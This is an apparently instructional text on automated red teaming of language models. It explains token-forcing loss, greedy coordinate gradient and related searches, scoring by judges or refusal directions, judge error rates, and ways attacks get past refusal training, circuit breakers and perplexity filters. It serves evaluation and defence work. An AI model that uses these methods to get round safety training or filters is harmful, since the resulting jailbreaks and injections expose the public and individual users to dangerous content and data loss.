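# Search algorithms over token sequences for automated red teaming

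## What is searched, and why it is hard

Automated red teaming uses a search algorithm to find inputs that make a language model fail. For example, the model might answer a request it should refuse, or follow an instruction that a third party hid in a document it was reading. Developers search for these inputs before releasing their own models, and outside evaluators do so to check how well a model resists them.

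*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red teaming to US military simulations of the 1960s that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. Much of this work is manual. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic released 38,961 attacks that people had written against its models. Hand-written tests are expensive, which limits their number and variety. A search algorithm can try a quarter of a million inputs in one run, most of which no person would think of writing.

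### Tokens, refusals and two kinds of failure

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply grows one token at a time. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second given the first, and so on.

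As a harmless example, suppose a user asks about the weather, and a tester wants the target model (the model under test) to begin its reply with "Purple kettles sing". If each word is one token and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.5, the phrase has probability 0.00001. The negative logarithm of that probability, about 11.5, is the token-forcing loss, and a lower loss means a more likely output. If the tester adds text to the question until the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss drops to about 0.17 and the model will usually produce the phrase.

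The tester controls only part of what the model reads. A chat application wraps the user's words in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and often with the developer's instructions in front. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this makes the search harder. The tokens just before the reply strongly influence it, and in a chat the template supplies those tokens.

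A model trained only on internet text mostly continues whatever it reads, including toxic text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses and on human judgements of its replies. Part of this training, called "refusal training" here, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It makes harmful replies less likely on the sorts of input that came up in training, but nobody can check all the other inputs. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a conjecture that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it will always leave the model open to adversarial prompts.

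A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else places text in an email, web page or file that the model will read, and the model follows that text instead of its user or developer. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, while injections harm particular people, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files. Unlike a jailbreak, injected text may have to look innocent to get past its reader or fit inside a document.

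According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers made some progress against prompt injection in 2025, and success rates fell over time. But attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about 50% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. An automated search can make many thousands of attempts.

### The task, stated formally

Write V for the vocabulary and L for the number of positions the search may fill. A candidate is a sequence x = (x₁, …, x_L) with every x_i in V. Everything else the model reads stays fixed: the template, the developer's instructions, the user's request. A failure score S(x) measures how close the target model comes to failing when x is in place. The task is:

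find x in Vᴸ that maximises S(x).

In the kettle example, S is the token-forcing loss with its sign reversed. When the L tokens go at the end of a prompt, x is an adversarial suffix. If one x has to work across many requests, S becomes an average over those requests, and the search is for a universal input. Jailbreaks and prompt injections both fit this formulation, but they differ in which tokens the search can change and what counts as failure.

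A tester rarely needs the true maximum. Any x is enough if the judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, classifies the response as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the search finds such an x.

The search space is very large. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 20 free positions allow 32,000²⁰ sequences, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer that tried a billion sequences every second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds to try them all. Nasr and colleagues give the standard budget of greedy coordinate gradient, a well-known method, as 500 steps with 512 candidates each. That is 256,000 sequences, or roughly one in every 5 × 10⁸⁴.

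The size of the search space doesn't fully explain the difficulty. A small colour image (224 by 224 pixels, 256 levels per colour value) has more than 10³⁶²,⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Yet when Carlini and colleagues attacked models that accept both images and text, they produced the toxic output they wanted in 100% of cases, with at most 500 search steps per image.

### Why small steps don't work on text

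Pixel values can change by small amounts. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a tiny increase in each pixel value. The searcher changes every pixel slightly in the direction that improves the score, computes a new gradient and repeats. Because each step is small, the gradient predicts its effect well.

Token numbers are only labels, so tokens 4,111 and 4,112 need not be similar. No token lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "tree", so the smallest change a search can make is to replace one whole token with another. Even a one-word change can alter the model's behaviour a lot.

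A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and its later computations respond smoothly to small changes in those numbers. A searcher with the weights can therefore adjust the embeddings directly, as if they were pixels, which Zou and colleagues found close to trivial. But the resulting embeddings generally match no actual token, and public chat interfaces accept only text. Some methods round to the nearest real tokens during the search. Zou and colleagues tested one of these, PEZ, on two open models, and it did not get either model to output any of the 100 exact strings they targeted.

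What survives is the gradient as a hint. Let e_w be the embedding of a token w, and ∇ the gradient of the loss at the embedding of the current token x_i. Replacing x_i with w should then change the loss by about

(e_w − e_{x_i}) · ∇.

The gradient gives a linear estimate of how replacing a token changes the loss. This estimate is often wrong, because the loss is nonlinear and replacing a token is a large change, but it takes little compute. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible single replacements. One backward pass gives an estimate for all of them, while exact scores would take 640,000 forward passes. Replacing two tokens at once gives around 2 × 10¹¹ options, and adding the two separate estimates ignores how the tokens interact.

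### What the searcher can see

Which methods are possible depends on access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Access | What the searcher sees | Search it permits |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, internal states and gradients | Gradient-guided token search, and all the methods below |
| Black-box with probabilities | The reply and the probabilities behind it | Random, beam and genetic search, with token-forcing loss as the score |
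| Black-box, outputs only | The reply alone | Attacker models and genetic search, with a score based on the reply |

An attacker model is a language model that writes candidate inputs meant to make the target model fail. The middle row assumes the searcher can see the probability of every token. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens gives the searcher less information, because the wanted token may not be among them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes the attacker's knowledge and capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A reported attack success rate means little unless it comes with a description of what the attacker knew and could do.

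Someone testing their own model already has white-box access. With less access, a tester can search on an open model and hope that the input transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. White-box access allows gradient-based attacks, but Nasr and colleagues consider these still unreliable on language models and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

### The loop

Nearly all of these methods run the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps. A bare version for the kettle phrase, starting from 20 arbitrary tokens after the weather question, goes like this:

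1. Propose: make 500 copies of the current sequence, each with one token replaced at random.
2. Score: run every copy through the target model and compute the token-forcing loss of "Purple kettles sing". Each run is one query.
3. Select: keep the copy with the lowest loss, if it improves on the current sequence.
4. Update: make that copy the current sequence and go back to step 1.

The loop ends when the judge accepts a reply or the budget runs out. This loop proposes changes without guidance, and its update only moves the starting point. Gradient-guided search uses the estimate above to propose better replacements. Genetic search keeps a pool of candidates and makes new ones by altering and combining them. An attacker model can generate the next batch from earlier attempts and their scores. With reinforcement learning, the update changes the attacker model's weights.

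People also follow this loop when they write a prompt, observe the result and revise it, and they remain strong competition for automated search. On a selected set of defended systems, the automated search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the participants in their red-teaming contest collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares one algorithm with the best result from more than 500 people, so it is weak evidence about the average tester.

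*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2025), a survey of the field, divides the problem differently, into a state space (whole prompts or only suffixes), a search goal and a search operation. Each part can be changed separately. A tester can keep the genetic algorithm and change the goal, or keep the goal and have an attacker model do the rewriting.

### From HotFlip to mid-2023

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the gradient hint to text attacks. It attacked a classifier that read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. One forward and one backward pass estimated the effect of every possible letter change, and a beam search, which carries several partial solutions forward at once, combined the changes. The attack made the classifier assign more than 90% of articles to a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. The changes barely affected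 human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Swapping whole words was much less successful. An attack on a classifier counts only if the text keeps its meaning, and under rules meant to ensure this, Ebrahimi and colleagues could change the classifier's label for only 2% of film reviews with one or two swaps. Searches for jailbreaks don't have this constraint, because a harmful answer is still wrong whatever gibberish is added to the prompt.

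Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for one short sequence that would work as an attack on any input. In a task that involves classifying whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy on the "follows" cases from 89.94% to 0.55%. They built the triggers using two models, and a third model not used in the search did just as badly. They also got GPT-2, an early text generator, to produce offensive text.

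*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search for a harmless purpose, to find tokens that would bring out what a model already knew. With the prompt it found, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a prompt written by hand. The search took the top few replacements according to the gradient, ran each one through the model and kept the best. This check makes up for much of the error in the gradient's straight-line estimate, and later methods kept it.

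No one had tried these searches on a chat model with refusal training until Carlini and colleagues did so in June 2023. The best available method, ARCA, could place up to 30 tokens after the user's question. It drew toxic output from GPT-2 in 84% of cases, but from Vicuna, a chat model with safety training, in only 8%. The low rate could have meant either that Vicuna was robust or that the search was weak.

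Researchers tested search algorithms on problems known to have a solution. They put vast numbers of short token sequences in front of Wikipedia passages, recorded what GPT-2 wrote next, and chose as targets harmless outputs that appeared about once in a million tries. This brute-force search had therefore already found an input for every target. ARCA found one in 11.1% of the tests, and a rival method, GBDA, in 3.1%. Even when ARCA could use ten times as many tokens, it succeeded in only 30.6%.

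So the search was weak. The tests ran only on GPT-2, so they didn't prove that Vicuna was vulnerable, but they removed the reason for thinking it was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed, partly because image attacks on similar models already did. Anyone whose search finds nothing today can use the same kind of test to determine whether the search is weak or the model is robust.

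Confirmation came about a month later, in July 2023, when Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient. The method is closely related to AutoPrompt and reliably got past the refusal training of open chat models.

A separate line of work uses language models as the testers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write questions for another and used a classifier to flag the bad replies. PAIR followed in October 2023, with an attacker model that revises its own failed attempts. Perez and colleagues deliberately kept to fluent questions that a user might really ask. Such questions make up a tiny part of Vᴸ, and a search that swaps tokens to lower the loss seldom finds them.

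## Choosing the score and the judge

A search algorithm finds inputs that score highly, but an input can score highly without causing the failure the tester had in mind. Because the search scores every candidate, scoring must take little compute. The score should also improve gradually as candidates get closer to causing a failure. The judge decides whether a response counts as a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from an ideal "oracle" that always applies the tester's criteria correctly. The closest thing to an oracle in practice is careful human review, which is too slow for more than a sample of responses.

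### The token-forcing loss

The token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the output the tester wants. That probability is a product with one factor per token, so the loss is a sum. For an output y = (y₁, …, y_H) and a whole input x, it is

L(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1}).

The tester already knows the target tokens, so the model doesn't have to generate a reply, and one forward pass gives all H terms.

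Suppose the target is again "Purple kettles sing", with one token per word, and a search has to choose between two candidates:

| Candidate | "Purple" | "kettles" | "sing" | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.288 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.216 | 1.53 |

Candidate A has the lower loss, so the search keeps it. This is the right choice if the software samples replies at random, since A produces the phrase 29% of the time and B only 22%. But many tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. If candidate A gives "Today" a 0.70 probability of being the first token, every reply starts with "Today" and the phrase never appears. Candidate B produces the phrase every time, because each of its tokens has a probability above one half and is therefore the most likely.

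### Why early attacks targeted an affirmative opening

For a jailbreak, the tester has to choose the target words. Zou and colleagues chose an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, expecting that a model which began this way would usually go on to comply. They give two reasons against targeting a complete harmful answer. A request can be answered in many ways, and some may be much more likely under the model than the one the tester wrote down. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a universal suffix. If the target were just the first token, such as "Sure", the search could find a suffix that makes the model drop the request and do something else.

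Splitting the probability of failure by how the reply begins shows the weakness of this target:

P(failure) = P(opening) × P(failure | opening) + P(no opening) × P(failure | no opening).

The token-forcing loss rewards only P(opening), the probability that the reply starts with the target words. If the model complies in 10% of the replies that start that way, a search that reaches zero loss succeeds 10% of the time.

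In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran greedy coordinate gradient 800 times against four models from the Llama and Gemma families and labelled the responses by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, realistic and on topic, and about 90% of attacks failed. Attacks that reached a lower loss got fewer outright refusals but more incomplete or unfaithful answers (some were sarcastic), so the failure rate stayed above 80%. Most responses still failed when the researchers wrote the target opening into the model's reply themselves, which brings the loss to zero without any search.

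The target can also be unnatural for a particular model. Llama 3 usually starts its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues shortened "Sure, here" to "Here", the search reached lower losses and succeeded more often. They then selected openings that each model was already fairly likely to produce and that tended to lead to complete answers. On Llama 3 this raised the success rate from 16% to 70%, and to 80% when the search could write the whole prompt. A tester who used only the standard opening would have greatly overestimated Llama 3's robustness.

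### Scoring whole responses

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example in which Gemma 1.1 7B had a probability of over 60% of starting with the target words, and then finished the reply harmlessly. They also saw models refuse in their first sentences and then answer anyway. Their solution is to score whole replies:

maximise E[R(y)], where y is a random reply to x.

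R(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1. If the judge is well calibrated, so that 70% of the replies it scores at 0.7 are harmful, the average score equals the probability of a harmful reply. The token-forcing loss is a special case in which the only sample is the fixed target and its reward R(y) is always 1.

Averaging over every possible reply is infeasible, so the method takes a few samples and applies REINFORCE, a standard formula from reinforcement learning. Each sample's weight is its own reward minus the average reward of the others. Suppose a tester wants poems about kettles and three replies get rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45, so the search favours inputs that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. The search target changes as the replies change.

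On 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that comes with its own judge models, greedy coordinate gradient had these success rates with each score:

| Target model | Affirmative opening | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

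Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to produce garbled text when it starts to write something harmful. The choice of score was a large part of why the 2% figure made this defence look almost unbreakable.

Geisler and colleagues also tested which part of the search benefits from the new score. They replaced the gradient with random token changes and used the new score only to pick the best candidate. This version beat ordinary greedy coordinate gradient by a large margin on Llama 3. At least on that model, a good score for selecting candidates mattered more than a good method of proposing them.

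Geisler and colleagues used the same HarmBench judge for the reward and the success count, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the judge's errors. They saw no systematic problem in a random sample of responses. They also tried the new score with a different search method, using one HarmBench judge for the reward and another for the final count. Success on Llama 3 still rose from 57% to 69%, though two judges from the same benchmark may well make the same mistakes.

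### Scores based on internal activations

Someone with white-box access can also score the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. Researchers average the activations on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones to get the refusal direction, r. If h is the list of activations for a candidate, then h · r / ‖r‖ measures how far h points in that direction, and the search looks for candidates that lower this number.

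Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, used both this direction and simple classifiers trained on the activations. They report success rates of 80–95% within minutes or even seconds on small Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, and checked ambiguous responses by hand. But this score has loopholes too. Their training examples leaned heavily towards hacking, and many of the inputs they found got a model to discuss bombs, but it then wrote a Python class named "Bomb".

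In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) searched for suffixes against Llama 2 7B and tested them on separate requests. Their results depend almost entirely on the judge. One judge is a phrase-matching rule that counts any reply without a stock refusal, such as "I cannot", as a success. Another is Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Attack | Phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench judge |
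|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Best activation-based score | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed from the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The activation-based suffix did almost as well as removing the refusal direction from the model itself when scored by phrase matching, but had almost no effect according to the other two judges. The bottom row shows that those judges can detect successes on these requests, so strictness alone doesn't explain their low numbers. The top row shows that phrase matching gives a 39% success rate even with no attack. These searches ran for only 200 steps, so they provide little evidence about the limits of the approach. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 76% success rate for its inputs when transferred to GPT-4o.

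### How often judges are wrong

A judge's false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it counts as failures of the target model. Its false negative rate is the share of real failures that it misses. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, measured both before testing PAIR, their attacker-model method. Three expert annotators labelled 100 pairs of prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks, and the researchers compared six judges with the majority vote:

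| Judge | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition (TDC) | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Phrase matching | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

With only about 50 harmless responses, misjudging one changes the false positive rate by two percentage points, so the small differences don't mean much. Chao and colleagues cared most about avoiding false positives and chose Llama Guard, which anyone can run, even though it missed nearly half of the jailbreaks. Someone looking for failures to fix might prefer GPT-4, because reading a false positive takes only a minute and a missed failure stays in the model.

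Chouldechova and colleagues show how these errors affect a reported success rate. If the true rate is α and each test case gets one attempt, the expected reported rate is

(1 − false negative rate) × α + false positive rate × (1 − α).

If the true success rate is 10%, the reported rate with phrase matching would be 0.84 × 0.10 + 0.23 × 0.90, or about 29%, and most of the reported successes would be false.

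Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose a model never fails, the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of its responses, and the search stops at the first flagged response. If the errors are independent, the search reports success with probability

1 − (1 − f)^K

after K attempts. With f = 1%, that is 39% of test cases after 50 attempts and 98% after 392. A 1% error rate sounds excellent, but it makes a perfectly safe model look completely broken.

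A real judge's errors aren't independent. A judge may never flag a plain refusal but nearly always flag a certain kind of rambling answer. If the target model never rambles that way, repeated attempts add few false positives. But a search that uses the judge as its score is rewarded for finding those answers.

The same formula applies to genuine failures, so success rates measured with different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up, and their judge flagged at least one response for 83% of requests. Any attack that gets 50 attempts per request should have to beat that rate.

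Evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests that judges are less reliable on newer models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the success rate of the same attacks on a small Qwen2.5 model as 93.3% by phrase matching and 62.6% using GPT-4o as the judge. On GPT-OSS-20B, phrase matching failed because the model rarely refused in the expected words, and the rate using GPT-4o was 4.0%. Model judges also overestimate success rates. In the hand-labelled data of Zhu and colleagues, 10% of attacks on Gemma 2 succeeded, while existing judges reported up to nearly 40%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the judges overestimate because developers built them on responses from older models, which mostly either refused outright or complied. Newer models more often start to answer and then say nothing useful.

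Estimates of judge accuracy from two large sets of human labels seem to conflict. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) labelled 2,000 responses for *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* and found that the HarmBench judge was right 92% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels in its audit and found that several judges, including the HarmBench judge, were close to chance. On some sets of responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench judge was right only 45% of the time.

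The difference probably comes from the samples. The audit covered only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Its accuracy test used equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless responses from this set. So 45% underestimates accuracy on all responses, and the audit can't measure how many harmful responses judges miss. But reported success rates count flagged responses, so errors on those matter most.

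The audit also shows that judge errors can reverse a ranking of attacks. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. After this correction, Best-of-N came last.

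### Which inputs count

A tester also has to choose a constraint on the inputs, and the search then maximises S(x) among the inputs that satisfy it. The simplest constraint is a length limit, such as 20 tokens. Another is fluency, which matters because a provider can easily filter out gibberish, and an injected instruction may have to pass for ordinary text.

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. For n tokens to which a language model gives probabilities p₁, …, p_n, it is

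(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_n)^(1/n).

Four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 4.5, as if the model had chosen among 4.5 equally likely tokens at each step. Random strings have a much higher perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the same per-token loss used in token forcing, but calculated on the input instead of the reply.

Perplexity depends on which model supplies the probabilities, so Boreiko and colleagues use a simple count. Their n-gram model estimates the probability of a token from how often it followed the previous one in a trillion tokens of text. It applies equally to every target model, and anyone can look up which word pairs made an input fail. An input passes if every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of normal text. This limit is very loose, because it allows pairs that are on average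 less likely than 1/32,000, the probability of each token when picking at random from a vocabulary of 32,000.

Even so, the filter stopped nearly all the inputs from greedy coordinate gradient and from a random search method when neither accounted for it. When the searches considered only inputs that pass the filter, average success over ten models fell slightly, from 28% to 24% for greedy coordinate gradient and from 89% to 82% for random search. Both still beat PAIR, which already writes fluent text and stayed at 13%. Testing only the original attacks would have made the filter look like a nearly complete defence.

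A stricter limit helps more but rejects more normal text. When the filter let through only 95% of normal text, it was hard to get above 25% on Llama 2 7B with random search. The filter also rejects normal text more often in some languages than in others. Even at the loose limit, it rejected 0.3% of a set of requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish.

### Checks for a gamed score

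The easiest check is to run the judge on responses to unmodified requests. Even if Cakar and colleagues had reported only phrase matching, the 39% without a suffix would have revealed the problem. The requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published test set and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

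Human reviewers should read a random sample of flagged responses, to estimate precision, and some unflagged ones, to see what the judge misses. Boreiko and colleagues hid from their labellers which attack and which model had produced each response. Reviewers also need a written criterion, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a successful attack. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a willing but useless answer as harmful, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted unrealistic answers as failed attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge errors separately for each target model and attack. In one of their examples, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

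Collecting several flagged responses for each test case, instead of stopping at the first, also raises confidence that the model failed. If one flagged response in five is genuine and the errors are independent, one flagged response gives 20% confidence and five give 67%.

A second judge that the search never used can catch inputs that exploit quirks of the first. It can't replace human review, since judges often make the same mistakes. For several kinds of request, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges that agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

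Finally, the tester should try the found input on cases that the search did not use. This means trying a universal suffix on new requests, and sampling new replies to an input found for a single request, because a search with thousands of attempts will sometimes stop at a lucky one. If the judge flags none of 100 new replies, the original success was either rare or a false positive. Rare failures still matter in a model with millions of users, so someone should read the original reply before discarding the result.

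## Gradient-guided search when the weights are available

After choosing a score and a judge, a tester needs a way to propose inputs. A tester who has the model's weights can use the gradient to find promising token swaps among the hundreds of thousands available. Greedy coordinate gradient is the best-known method for this, and most later white-box methods modify it.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

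Hold every token fixed except the one at position i. The loss then depends only on that token's embedding, e. If ∇ is the gradient of the loss L at e, then for a small step d

L(e + d) ≈ L(e) + ∇ · d.

Replacing the current token x with another token w moves the embedding by d = e_w − e_x. Substituting this step gives the estimate introduced earlier:

change in loss ≈ ∇ · (e_w − e_x).

In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues used one-hot vectors to estimate how swapping one token for another changes the loss. A one-hot vector has an entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is present and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding table gives that token's embedding, so software can compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry. For token w, this derivative is ∇ · e_w, where ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position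 and e_w is the embedding of w. Replacing token x with w lowers the entry for x from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for w from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in loss is ∇ · e_w minus ∇ · e_x.

The second term is the same for every replacement at a given position, so ranking the replacements requires computing only ∇ · e_w. Shin and colleagues point out that doing this for the whole vocabulary takes as many multiplications as the model's last layer uses to predict one token.

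*ADAPT* (2026) uses these searches to find prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a model. It treats the gradient's ability to predict the effect of a real swap as an assumption. HotFlip relied heavily on this assumption. Its beam search computed a new gradient after each letter change but ranked sequences of changes by adding up the gradient estimates, without calculating exact losses.

### A toy example where the estimate is wrong

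Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, each embedding is a pair of numbers, and the tester controls one position. The harmless target is a reply that starts with "Purple". In this toy model, a token with embedding (a, b) gives a token-forcing loss of

L(a, b) = 0.2 + (a − 1)² + (b − 0.5)².

The position holds "lamp", which is at (0, 0). The loss is 1.45, so "Purple" has a probability of 23%. The gradient at "lamp" is (−2, −1), so swapping in a token at (a, b) would change the loss by an estimated −2a − b.

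| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | True change | Probability of "Purple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| river | (3, 0) | −6 | +3 | 1% |
| stone | (1, 1) | −3 | −1 | 64% |
| violet | (0, 2) | −2 | +2 | 3% |
| spoon | (−1, 0) | +2 | +3 | 1% |

The estimate ranks "river" first, but "river" is tied for the worst choice. The predicted drop of 6 is impossible, because the loss starts at 1.45 and can't go below zero. The estimate leaves out the curvature of the loss. In this example, the true change equals the estimate plus the squared length of the step, which is 9 for "river" and 2 for "stone".

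A search that took the candidate with the best estimate would reduce the probability of "Purple" from 23% to 1%. A search that ran the two candidates with the best estimates through the model would find "stone" in two forward passes. Later methods therefore use the gradient only to shortlist candidates.

### Greedy coordinate gradient, line by line

The method is "greedy" because it takes the best candidate at each step without looking ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. Zou and colleagues used 20 free tokens, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, 512 candidates per step and 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one step works like this:

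1. Run the current suffix through the model once forward and once backward. The gradients give an estimate for all 640,000 single swaps.
2. At each of the 20 positions, keep the 256 tokens with the best estimates. This leaves 5,120 swaps, or 0.8% of the total.
3. Build 512 candidates. For each one, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
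4. Run all 512 candidates through the model and compute their exact losses.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the current suffix.

Each step tests at most 0.08% of the possible single-token swaps. A full run computes fewer exact losses than checking all the single-token swaps of the first suffix would require.

Step 3 ignores the order of the shortlist, which is reasonable because the estimates are rough. Any particular swap on the shortlist has about a 10% chance of appearing among the 512 candidates, so the search usually misses the best one. But it has a 99% chance of including at least one swap from the best 1% of the shortlist, which is normally enough to make progress.

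In the original algorithm, the best of the 512 candidates replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the tester should save the best suffix found so far. *FlashRT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant that accepts a candidate only if it improves on the best one so far.

### The difference from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt also shortlists replacement tokens and checks them with forward passes, but it chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. If no swap at that position helps, the step doesn't improve the prompt. Greedy coordinate gradient spreads the same number of candidates over all 20 positions.

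Zou and colleagues compared the two on 100 harmful strings, which the target model had to output exactly, and on single harmful requests, where any real attempt to comply counted as a success. They also tested PEZ and GBDA, which search over continuous values instead of swapping tokens.

| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna 7B | Exact strings, Llama 2 7B | Requests, Vicuna 7B | Requests, Llama 2 7B |
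|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Making a model output an exact string is a good test of a search algorithm. Checking for success only requires comparing two strings, so there are no judging errors, and a roughly correct output doesn't count. On Vicuna, the two leading methods are 63 points apart on strings but only 4 points apart on requests, because the requests were too easy to separate the methods.

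The comparison may slightly favour greedy coordinate gradient. Both methods could try 512 candidates per step, using a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. But AutoPrompt changes only one position per step, so it had at most 256 different swaps to try. This seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as 88% to 25%.

### Many requests and several models

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues sum the gradients from several requests before making the shortlist, and sum the losses before choosing the best candidate. They first limit the length of each request's gradient so that no single request dominates the total. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than starting with all of them, and it saves computation early on, since a step needs 12,800 forward passes with 25 requests but only 512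 with one.

On Llama 2, a suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 new ones. Separate searches for single requests succeeded only 56% of the time. Many of the failed searches therefore probably missed suffixes that existed, so a tester who ran only single-request searches would have underestimated the model's vulnerability.

The same method can also add gradients from several models to find suffixes that transfer across models. The models must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that each entry in the gradient refers to the same token in every model.

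### Better proposals

Several later methods try to improve the shortlist. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in the toy example, where a long step in a mediocre direction beat a short step in a good one. It first keeps the tokens whose direction from the current embedding best matches the downhill direction, ignoring distance, and then samples from them, favouring larger estimated improvements. The match (1 would be perfect) is 0.95 for "stone", 0.89 for "river" and 0.45 for "violet", so "stone" moves to the top. But if "river" also makes the shortlist, the second stage is more likely to pick it than "stone", so the search still needs the forward pass.

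Another problem is that the gradient can change a lot from one step to the next. MAC, a 2024 variant, adds momentum by combining the current gradient with those from earlier steps. Swaps that looked good several times in a row then rank higher than swaps that looked good once.

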